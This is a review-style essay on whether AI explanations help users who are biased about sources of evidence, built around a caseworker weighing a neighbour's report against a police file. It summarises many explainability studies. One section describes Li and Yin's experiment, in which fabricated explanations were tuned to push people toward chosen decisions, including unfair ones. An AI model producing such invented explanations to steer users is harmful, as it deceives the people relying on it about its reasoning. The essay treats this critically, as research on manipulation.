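| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 |

"Risk of bias" here refers to faults in how researchers ran or reported a study, such as not describing how they assigned people to groups. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. Studies with worse ratings reported larger benefits (p = 0.02 for the difference). Without the high-risk studies, the effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

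The differences between kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), but they could also be real, since the interval for counterfactuals alone runs from −0.26 to 0.21. Haag's comparison did not include cited documents, the format that shows a reader most about a source, so we can't tell from it whether showing the source would help.

Averages like these also can't reveal a source bias. One explanation could raise correct decisions by two percentage points whether a case rests on a police file or a neighbour's report, leaving the gap between the sources unchanged. Another could raise them by 12 points for police files and lower them by eight for neighbours' reports. If the two kinds of case are equally common, both explanations produce an average gain of two points, but the second widens the gap by 20 points. Haag would have needed data on users' trust to look for such a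 pattern, and lists trust among the influences the meta-analysis could not examine.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a November 2026 experiment whose results fit the small average. Written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined different kinds of data into one piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind. There was no detectable difference between the explanations' effect on how often people followed right advice and their effect on how often people followed wrong advice. Part of the gain may therefore have come from people following the AI more often, which improves appropriate reliance whenever the AI is mostly right.

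### One explanation, two kinds of reader

Whether an explanation fails its user also depends on the user's training. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American students taking a university course in AI with 83 online workers who had no background in AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone watched videos of three robots making identical moves across a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. One robot gave reasons in plain English, one only announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

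The numbers were the robot's estimates of the future reward from each possible move. They could show which move the robot rated highest but not why. Participants did not know what the numbers were.

Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the others. The AI students had 2.15 times the online workers' odds of ranking the number robot higher, while the online workers had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher. The students found the announcing robot easier to understand but thought the number robot was more intelligent. Many believed they could use its numbers to diagnose faults. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. Some online workers were impressed because they couldn't understand the output, and one "deemed it to be intelligent" for that reason.

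Ehsan and colleagues call this an unwarranted faith in numbers. Participants in their study ranked robots but made no decisions, and students may differ from online workers in ways besides their knowledge of AI. The study also didn't vary where any evidence came from. Still, it raises a possibility that the critic's argument leaves out. The figure "+0.09" might make the neighbour's report seem more precise than it is, and a caseworker who is impressed by numbers might then believe him more, which would narrow her source gap for a bad reason.

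### When leaving a bias alone is a failure

Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations: getting people to adopt a system, justifying particular decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping people learn. Feature attribution can show a developer whether the county's model relies on neighbours' reports. If that is all she wants to know, the explanation hasn't failed her by leaving out whether the neighbours are honest.

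Developers have beliefs about sources too. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that explanations help developers discard most medical models before testing, because they show that the models are clinically implausible. That saves patients from bad models if the developers are right about what is plausible. But a developer who wrongly thinks that patients' own reports are worthless would also discard good models that rely on those reports, and the models would never reach a trial that could reveal her mistake.

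Explanations can also lead people to reject a model they should reject. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP, by using them to explain biased models to people without expertise in machine learning. The better people understood a model, the more bias they saw in it and the less they trusted it. The researchers then redesigned the displays and confirmed that clearer ones reduced trust. Because the models were biased, users were better off trusting them less.

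People don't always notice, as the trust-junk experiment showed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites another example, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

A caseworker who misjudges how reliable neighbours are can also use the display to discard sound reports. Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can give people an excuse to reject helpful output they disagree with. Revealing the source therefore doesn't help this caseworker, because it helps only readers who can tell which sources deserve rejection.

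### Where classifications of failure put prior beliefs

Bove and colleagues divide explanation failures into those caused by the system and those that arise in the user's interpretation. The second group consists of mismatches, where the format isn't what the user needed; counterintuitive explanations, whose content contradicts an expert's prior knowledge; and biased inferences, where a cognitive bias distorts how the user reads the explanation. They add that a counterintuitive explanation need not be a failure, because it may reveal a fault in the model or teach the expert something.

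The caseworker's problem doesn't fit neatly into any of these. She isn't surprised that the model used the report, so the explanation isn't counterintuitive. She may interpret "+0.09" correctly and still be wrong about the neighbour. "Mismatch" comes closest if it covers an explanation that answers a different question from hers, though Bove and colleagues mainly mean a mismatch in form and level of detail.

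The classification matters because it suggests a remedy. For counterintuitive explanations, Bove and colleagues describe methods that build the user's knowledge into the explanation, or even change the model so that its explanations agree with what experts know. If the expert mistakenly distrusts neighbours, such a method might treat that distrust as knowledge, put the police file first and leave the neighbour out. She would find the explanation satisfying, but it would not correct her bias.

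Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning her picture of how things work. They count conflict with that model as a cause of harm when the reason for the conflict is unclear. But they also recognise that a doctor may follow flawed advice because its explanation agrees with what he already thinks, so an explanation needs more than fit to be good. For somebody with a source bias, a good explanation may have to conflict with her mental model and give her a reason to change it.

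### Abandoning explanations or defending them

Afroogh and colleagues want to move beyond XAI, at least for explanations that a separate method produces after a complex model has made its prediction. They argue that a faithful account of a large neural network is too complicated for most users, while a simple one misrepresents what the network does. They also say that XAI has mainly benefited developers looking for faults, although the field's stated aim was to help users decide when to trust a system.

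The dilemma is real for large networks, but the caseworker would have the same trouble with the neighbour even if the model were a simple weighted sum. Neither better explanations of the model nor a model that people can read directly would help with this.

Afroogh and colleagues propose instead that qualified experts test AI systems against real outcomes and certify the ones that work. They compare such systems to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works. Certification could help the caseworker more than feature attribution does. If independent testers found the scores accurate for families reported by neighbours, she would have some reason to accept the score without deciding whether this neighbour was honest.

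But a certificate is also a source. Some Dutch clinicians said they would automatically trust a certified device, but a mother who distrusts the county is unlikely to trust a certificate it issued. A certificate also describes performance across many families, and the prediction about hers may be based on a neighbour's lie.

Cinà and colleagues defend explanations in healthcare against seven criticisms, one of which is that users prefer explanations that confirm their beliefs. They accept this and answer that users need training. They point out that many researchers misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that science should give up significance tests. The analogy shows that misuse isn't a sufficient reason to abandon a tool, but not that training works, and the persistence of bad statistics after decades of teaching is discouraging. Training is at least feasible for clinicians, since European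 rules on medical devices already regulate it, but people reading the news on their phones get none.

Their stronger argument is that users can check individual predictions. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense. This mostly tests whether glucose is relevant, not whether the laboratory mixed up two samples. But doctors also compare results that conflict, such as a scan that suggests an infection and a blood test that doesn't. If an explanation directs a doctor to the doubtful result and she has other evidence to compare it with, the explanation can help her judge the source even if it contains no information about the source's reliability. The caseworker could do the same if she had an independent witness.

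Cinà and colleagues want explanations as well as clinical trials, because a model that passed its trial may become less reliable when the data change, and someone on the ward has to notice. Afroogh and colleagues make a good case against relying on explanations to produce trust, but it doesn't rule out using them to find errors.

### Who has a legitimate complaint

| Stakeholder | What she wants to know | Does an explanation that ignores the source fail her? |
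|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which inputs the model relies on | No |
| Auditor | Whether the model uses a forbidden input | No, if the explanation is faithful |
| Auditor | Whether the records behind an input are accurate | Yes |
| Physician with an X-ray | Whether the advice is right | Usually not, because she can look |
| Caseworker | Whether to act on a report she can't check | Yes, if her trust in the source is mistaken |
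| Parent | What to dispute | Partly |

The complaint is strongest for the caseworker. She has to act on the neighbour's word, which she can't verify, and her agency has given her an explanation that is supposed to help. If she is wrong about the neighbour, the explanation doesn't correct her and may remind her of her doubts. Even then, the fault lies more with the agency for treating SHAP's calculation as enough than with SHAP, which calculates what its designers intended. Whether an explanation designed for her problem would help more, and whether a track record would help more than any explanation, are separate questions.

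The parent's case is harder. A line that names the neighbour gives the mother something to dispute, but she can't show from "+0.09" that he lied. More information about him would help her argue that he did, but it could also expose him to reprisals. Martens and colleagues list disclosing personal information among the ways explanations do harm. The county might reasonably give the caseworker the neighbour's history of calls and tell the mother only that somebody reported her children alone at night.

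## Explanations designed to deal with source bias

A caseworker who can't check the neighbour's report needs an explanation that tells her more than "+0.09". What would help depends on how her bias affects her judgment. She may trust neighbours too little. That distrust may also affect how she interprets the report, how she weighs it against the rest of the file, and whether she looks at evidence in the neighbour's favour. Researchers have proposed designs for each of these problems and tested several of those designs. But the tests didn't attribute the same evidence to both a trusted and a distrusted source, so they show only indirectly whether the designs reduce source bias.

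### A track record beside the source

The most direct design corrects her opinion of the neighbour. Next to his report, the screen could show that investigators checked four of his earlier calls and confirmed three. This record gives her a reason to trust him more, which the contribution does not.

The raw figure could still mislead her, because four calls are very few. Suppose that investigators confirm 60 per cent of neighbours' reports across the county, and that this average deserves as much weight as ten of a neighbour's own calls. Her best estimate for this neighbour is (6 + 3)/(10 + 4), or 64 per cent, not 75. For a neighbour whose only earlier call proved false, it would be 6/11, or 55 per cent, not zero. If the screen showed only the raw records, she would be a little too trusting of the first neighbour and much too suspicious of the second.

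The records may also be skewed. If the agency investigates a neighbour's report only when something else in the file supports it, the share of investigated reports that are confirmed will overstate how often neighbours' reports are accurate in general.

A similar design describes who collected the records the model learned from, how many people they cover and which groups are missing. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports interviews about training data attribution, which identifies the past cases that most influenced a prediction. The end users interviewed didn't know what data their systems had learned from and liked the idea of finding out.

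In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) went further and let users change the training data. Seventy healthcare experts worked with a model that predicts diabetes. One version of the screen described the training data, another showed which inputs and rules the model relied on, and a third did both. The experts could remove inputs or patients they considered unsuitable, or have the software correct problems it had flagged, then retrain the model. Those who saw both kinds of explanation improved the model most, although they found the task more demanding.

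The screens that described the data included a quality score, which fell if the data had problems such as outliers, duplicates or too few examples of one outcome. Scores above 80 counted as good and those below 50 as poor. Checks like these can't detect lies, so the data could still score well if every neighbour in the county had made up his report and clerks had entered the reports neatly.

Anik and Bunt (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, warn that explanations of a model's training data can do harm as well as good. They can also fail to change decisions. In the myeloma experiment, most physicians kept following a model after learning that its training data included no patients like theirs.

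### Judging the report before seeing who made it

An agency could also hide the source at first. The caseworker would read that a caller had reported children alone at night, judge how serious this would be if true, and only then learn that the caller was a neighbour. This is meant to stop her opinion of the source from affecting how she reads the content.

Hiding the source does no harm when the content can be judged without it. Whether a comment contains a fallacy doesn't depend on who wrote it, and in Nahar and colleagues' study, people who saw no label judged fallacies at least as harshly as those who saw any of the labels. But the caseworker can't judge the neighbour's report by its content alone, because most of its value as evidence depends on who made it.

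We can use the source-reliability model to estimate how much hiding the source would distort the caseworker's judgement. In the earlier example, she rates the reliability of police officers at 0.8 and of neighbours at 0.4, so a report raises her belief from 0.3 to 0.79 if it comes from an officer and to 0.50 if it comes from a neighbour. If she knows only that the caller is equally likely to be either, the likelihood ratio is 4 and her belief rises to 0.63 in both cases. If her ratings were right, that is 16 percentage points too low for an officer's report and 13 points too high for a neighbour's.

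If neighbours actually deserve 0.8, both reports should take her to 0.79. Without blinding, she is 29 points too low on the neighbour's report and correct on the officer's, while with blinding she is 16 points too low on both. Blinding removes the gap between sources but slightly increases her total error, because she still underrates neighbours and now thinks any caller might be one.

Revealing the source afterwards avoids this loss and keeps her first answer on record. If she rated being left alone overnight as very serious, then dropped the case on learning that a neighbour had called, her supervisor can see that the source changed her decision. This would help the agency detect source bias but not correct it. She may also guess the source from the content, since a caller who heard crying through the wall is obviously a neighbour. When Warren and colleagues removed the names from cited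 documents, some participants judged the sources by the documents' style.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on a related procedure, in which people make a decision before they see an AI's recommendation. People relied less on wrong recommendations under this procedure, but experts also made less use of advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. People may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given, so a caseworker who has called a report serious might then believe an unreliable caller too readily.

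### Evidence the user already accepts

A doctor who distrusts a model but trusts clinical trials might accept its advice if the screen also showed a trial that supports the same treatment. The trial gives her a second reason to accept the advice, without trying to improve her opinion of the model. The doctors Yang's team interviewed at Cornell preferred published studies to an account of how the AI worked, but that preference doesn't show that the studies improved decisions.

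The main danger is how the software picks studies. If researchers test a worthless drug in 20 trials, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one trial will show a significant benefit. Software that looks for studies supporting the model's advice will therefore often find one even when the advice is bad, and the doctor will trust that advice as much as she trusts trials. The software should instead search for studies of the patient's condition and treatment options, and include those that contradict the model's advice.

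Even an honest search can leave a source bias in place. If the doctor unfairly dismisses studies of patient records, showing her evidence from trials does nothing to correct that bias. She will follow the model more often where trials exist and no more often elsewhere, so the gap in how she treats the two kinds of evidence will widen. An experimenter could check for this by describing the same findings as a trial to some doctors and as a study of records to others, with and without the model's advice.

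### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) argues that software should stop recommending an answer and justifying it. He compares two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always gives you an answer and reasons for it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

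His proposal, evaluative AI, follows Prudence. It builds on research finding that experts first narrow down their options by intuition, then look for evidence about each one. Miller intends it for decisions with fairly high stakes, made by someone who is accountable for them and has time to explore. A child welfare referral meets the first two conditions, but meets the third only if the caseworker isn't too busy. Instead of being shown the score of 0.42, she would choose a hypothesis, such as "the children are in danger", and see the evidence for and against it. She could then do the same for "the children are safe".

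Le and colleagues measure each piece of evidence by its weight:

weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

Here P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true, and P(e | not h) is its probability if h is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The ratio inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio from the source-reliability model. For the hypothesis that the children were alone, a report from a neighbour trusted at 0.4 has a likelihood ratio of 2.33 and so a weight of 0.85 (using natural logarithms). The caseworker's starting belief of 0.3 corresponds to log odds of −0.85. Adding the two gives log odds of 0, or a probability of 0.50. If she trusted the neighbour at 0.8, the weight would be 2.20.

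The formula can therefore account for the source if somebody estimates the probabilities separately for callers with good and bad records, which Le and colleagues' system doesn't do. Their system also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, so it would count the neighbour twice if he had also prompted the police call-outs.

Le and colleagues suggest that people should also be free to multiply each weight by how important they think the evidence is. A doctor examining a picture of a mole could set the multiplier to zero for the patient's dense hair, which has nothing to do with cancer. But a caseworker who is biased against neighbours could just as easily set it to zero for their evidence, which would build her bias into the calculation.

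To test the design, Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Each person judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about six of them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in an answer and whether it was right, so a lower score is better.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong (%) | Disagreed when it was right (%) | Brier score |
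|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and the evidence about it | 73.9 | 17.8 | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54.2 | 41.3 | 0.295 |
| Evidence about all three prices, no recommendation | 53.3 | 24.4 | 0.267 |

Evidence about all three prices gave the best Brier score and took no longer to use. The score still wasn't good, since putting 50 per cent on every answer would have scored 0.25. The difficult mix of houses also favoured designs that make people follow the model less. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the third group would respond correctly to it more often than the first only if the model was right less than about 76 per cent of the time.

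The second group's results are the closest thing here to a test of blinding. Hiding the recommendation protected people from wrong advice, but they also lost much of the benefit of right advice because they didn't know which price the evidence was about. In a separate experiment, 95 people explained their choices. Those who couldn't see the recommendation mostly ignored the evidence and relied on the features of the house. People who saw evidence about all three prices used it more, which was a mistake when the evidence was misleading. For one house whose actual price was high, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and strongly against a high one, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

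*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant differences in accuracy between groups given different kinds of AI help or none (p = 0.154). In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each one, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Brier scores, where lower is better, averaged 0.173 with only a recommendation, 0.185 with only evidence, 0.201 with both, 0.200 with no help, and 0.230 for the evaluative AI group, who had to press buttons to see the evidence.

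The two results are compatible. Kornowicz's participants chose between two answers, not three, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and seeing both sides told them little more than an ordinary explanation would. The evidence consisted of SHAP contributions, not weights of evidence. Only 63 per cent of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round, whereas Le and colleagues showed it to all their participants. A Brier score based on four decisions per person is also very noisy.

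Evaluative AI might help with a bias against the AI as an adviser, since it gives no recommendation for the caseworker to reject. It helps less with her bias against the neighbour, because she would still discount his report when it appeared among the evidence that the children are in danger.

### Explanations fitted to the user's beliefs

People who explain something to one another usually pick out the reasons that matter to the listener. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang et al., 2023) applies this idea to a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. The explanation method LIME highlighted the ten words that had mattered most to the model, but some of them, such as "this" and "to", made no sense to readers as reasons. A second model learned which words people considered relevant and greyed out the others. This kept the explanation more faithful than deleting them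 would have, because readers could still see what the first model had relied on.

In the first experiment, with 118 people, some participants taught the second model their own preferences. They felt they understood the AI better and found it more useful, but did not judge the reviews any more accurately. People were also poor at stating what they believed. Those who had to think of relevant words themselves listed only 11 on average, and their ten most common choices were all positive, such as "masterpiece". Those who instead assessed words the AI had highlighted marked 52 as relevant on average.

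In the second experiment, with 161 people, the preferences came from the earlier participants who had marked the highlighted words. On randomly chosen reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6 to 81.8 per cent, and people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions 31.5 per cent of the time instead of 44.4 per cent. The fixed set of 20 reviews from the first experiment showed no such gain, although Lai and colleagues think two unusually hard reviews distorted those results.

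This method works if the people who supply the preferences are right about what is relevant. Most English speakers know that "annoying" is more informative about a film than "this". But if a panel of caseworkers shares a prejudice against neighbours, the software will grey out the neighbour's report for everyone, including new staff who had no opinion. Asking the caseworker for her own preferences would give the same result, and she would probably find the explanation easier to understand.

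Lai and colleagues also mention the possibility of emphasising reasons that a user would find surprising. For a caseworker who distrusts neighbours, the software could highlight this neighbour's good record. It would have to show the record and not just the disputed report, because the employment counsellors made worse decisions when an explanation listed the feature they disagreed about.

### Correcting a bias or manipulating trust

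A model of a caseworker's beliefs can also be used to exploit them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recorded how 272 people responded to an AI's recommendations and explanations in four tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. They trained a small neural network to predict these responses, then used it to search for explanations that would push people towards a chosen decision. These explanations were made up, because the search started from random numbers and never queried the AI. The only constraint was that the contributions in each explanation, added together, had to support the AI's recommendation.

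The invented explanations worked on new participants. When Li and Yin used them to steer people toward unfair decisions, such as treating Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to, people's decisions became significantly less fair by at least one measure in three of the four tasks. When they steered people toward the most accurate decisions possible, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. In both cases, people rated the invented explanations about as transparent and useful as genuine ones from SHAP and LIME.

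So better decisions and satisfied users don't show that an explanation is honest. A county that thought its staff underrated neighbours as a source could display "+0.30" instead of the model's actual "+0.09", and some children might be safer as a result. But the caseworker would have a false belief about the model and couldn't tell when the county had misjudged her. If she found out, she would have good reason to doubt every explanation the county showed her.

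A better test is whether the explanation would still work if she knew why the county had chosen it. A fair track record passes this test, since the county could tell her that it shows callers' records because staff tend to underrate neighbours, and the record would be just as informative. The invented "+0.30" fails, and so does a list of the neighbour's confirmed calls that leaves out the false ones, even though everything on the list is true.

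*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026) shows how much true statements can mislead. The model in this experiment predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its stated accuracy of 93.7 per cent was correct and sounds impressive, but a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time. The most detailed display also listed similar candidates with their real exam results. If it had listed the model's predictions for them, people might have noticed that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

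The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. Participants who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others. They also rated their trust in the model higher, at 25.3, than those who saw the simplest display, at 16.8. Even among those who saw the simplest display, only 12 of 28 raised a problem with race or gender.

Every version named a prestigious university, so the experiment tests the effect of the amount of information but can't show how much the name contributed. It is still a warning for anyone who builds a provenance display, because such a display might include the same kinds of detail, such as the size of a dataset, the name of its makers and an overall accuracy figure. If a county admitted that it had added these details because people find them reassuring, they would probably stop reassuring people.

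The county also needs to be right that its staff are biased, and it may not be the best judge of that if it is under pressure to investigate more families.

### Explanations that nobody opens

A track record can't help a caseworker who doesn't look at it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) uses a theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein to explain why people ignore information. According to the theory, people consider whether knowing something would help them act, how it would make them feel, and whether it would improve their understanding. They often misjudge all three. The paper reports no experiment, so its claims about AI explanations are hypotheses.

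The hypotheses suggest that the people who most need to see a source's record would be the least likely to read it. A caseworker who is sure that neighbours lie will see no use in opening a neighbour's record. She may also prefer not to find out that callers she dismissed were telling the truth. And if she thinks she already knows what neighbours are like, she won't expect to learn anything.

Suppose a record completely removed a 20-point source gap for everyone who read it, and 63 per cent of caseworkers read it, the same share as opened the evidence every time in Kornowicz's evaluative AI group. An overall gap of about 7 points would remain if readers and non-readers were equally biased to begin with, and a larger one if non-readers were more biased.

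An agency could show the record to everyone by default, but only where the report has a large effect on the score. Beretta and Rinzivillo point out that too much explanation splits people's attention and can give them a false sense of control over the outcome, and this restriction could limit both harms.

### Warning people about bias as they decide

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried to make people's decisions fairer by warning them about an AI's bias. The 48 American participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles included a photograph, a criminal record, sex and race. Daish and colleagues made the criminal records equally serious for every group. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how strongly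 the AI was biased for or against an ethnic group. The AI was simulated. Its recommendations were right half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts.

Daish and colleagues measured each person's bias as the size of the difference between their accuracy for Black and for white candidates, whichever group it favoured. They did the same for men and women. The first two columns of gaps below show their averages, in percentage points. The last column shows the average gap to expect from unbiased people who are right 60 per cent of the time, which is about how accurate the participants were.

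| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The charts may have helped, but these results can't establish that. The gaps in accuracy between Black and white candidates are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the rate one would expect from the growing number of decisions. Someone who decides eight cases alone sees four Black and four white candidates, so a single mistake changes the accuracy for one group by 25 points. With 32 cases, it changes it by about 6. Daish and colleagues concluded from an earlier simulation that the unequal numbers of decisions wouldn't matter, which is hard to reconcile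 with this calculation.

People's decisions to deny parole also seemed to improve. The share of denials that were correct averaged 45.3 per cent when people decided alone and 62.8 per cent with the charts. The first figure seems too low, because half of the candidates had reoffended and people were right 60 per cent of the time, so more than half of all denials must have been correct. People who denied parole only once or twice in eight cases probably distorted the average. Overall accuracy was about 60 per cent in every condition. People found the version with charts the hardest to use.

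Even a sound result would have been indirect evidence about source bias, because race and sex were characteristics of the candidates, not of whoever supplied the information. The same idea could work for sources. A caseworker might see a warning that her team screens out neighbours' reports more often than equally accurate police reports. To test the warning, researchers would have to give every group the same number of cases. They would also have to subtract uptake of the neighbour's reports from uptake of the officer's and keep any negative differences negative, so that chance differences in opposite directions cancel out.
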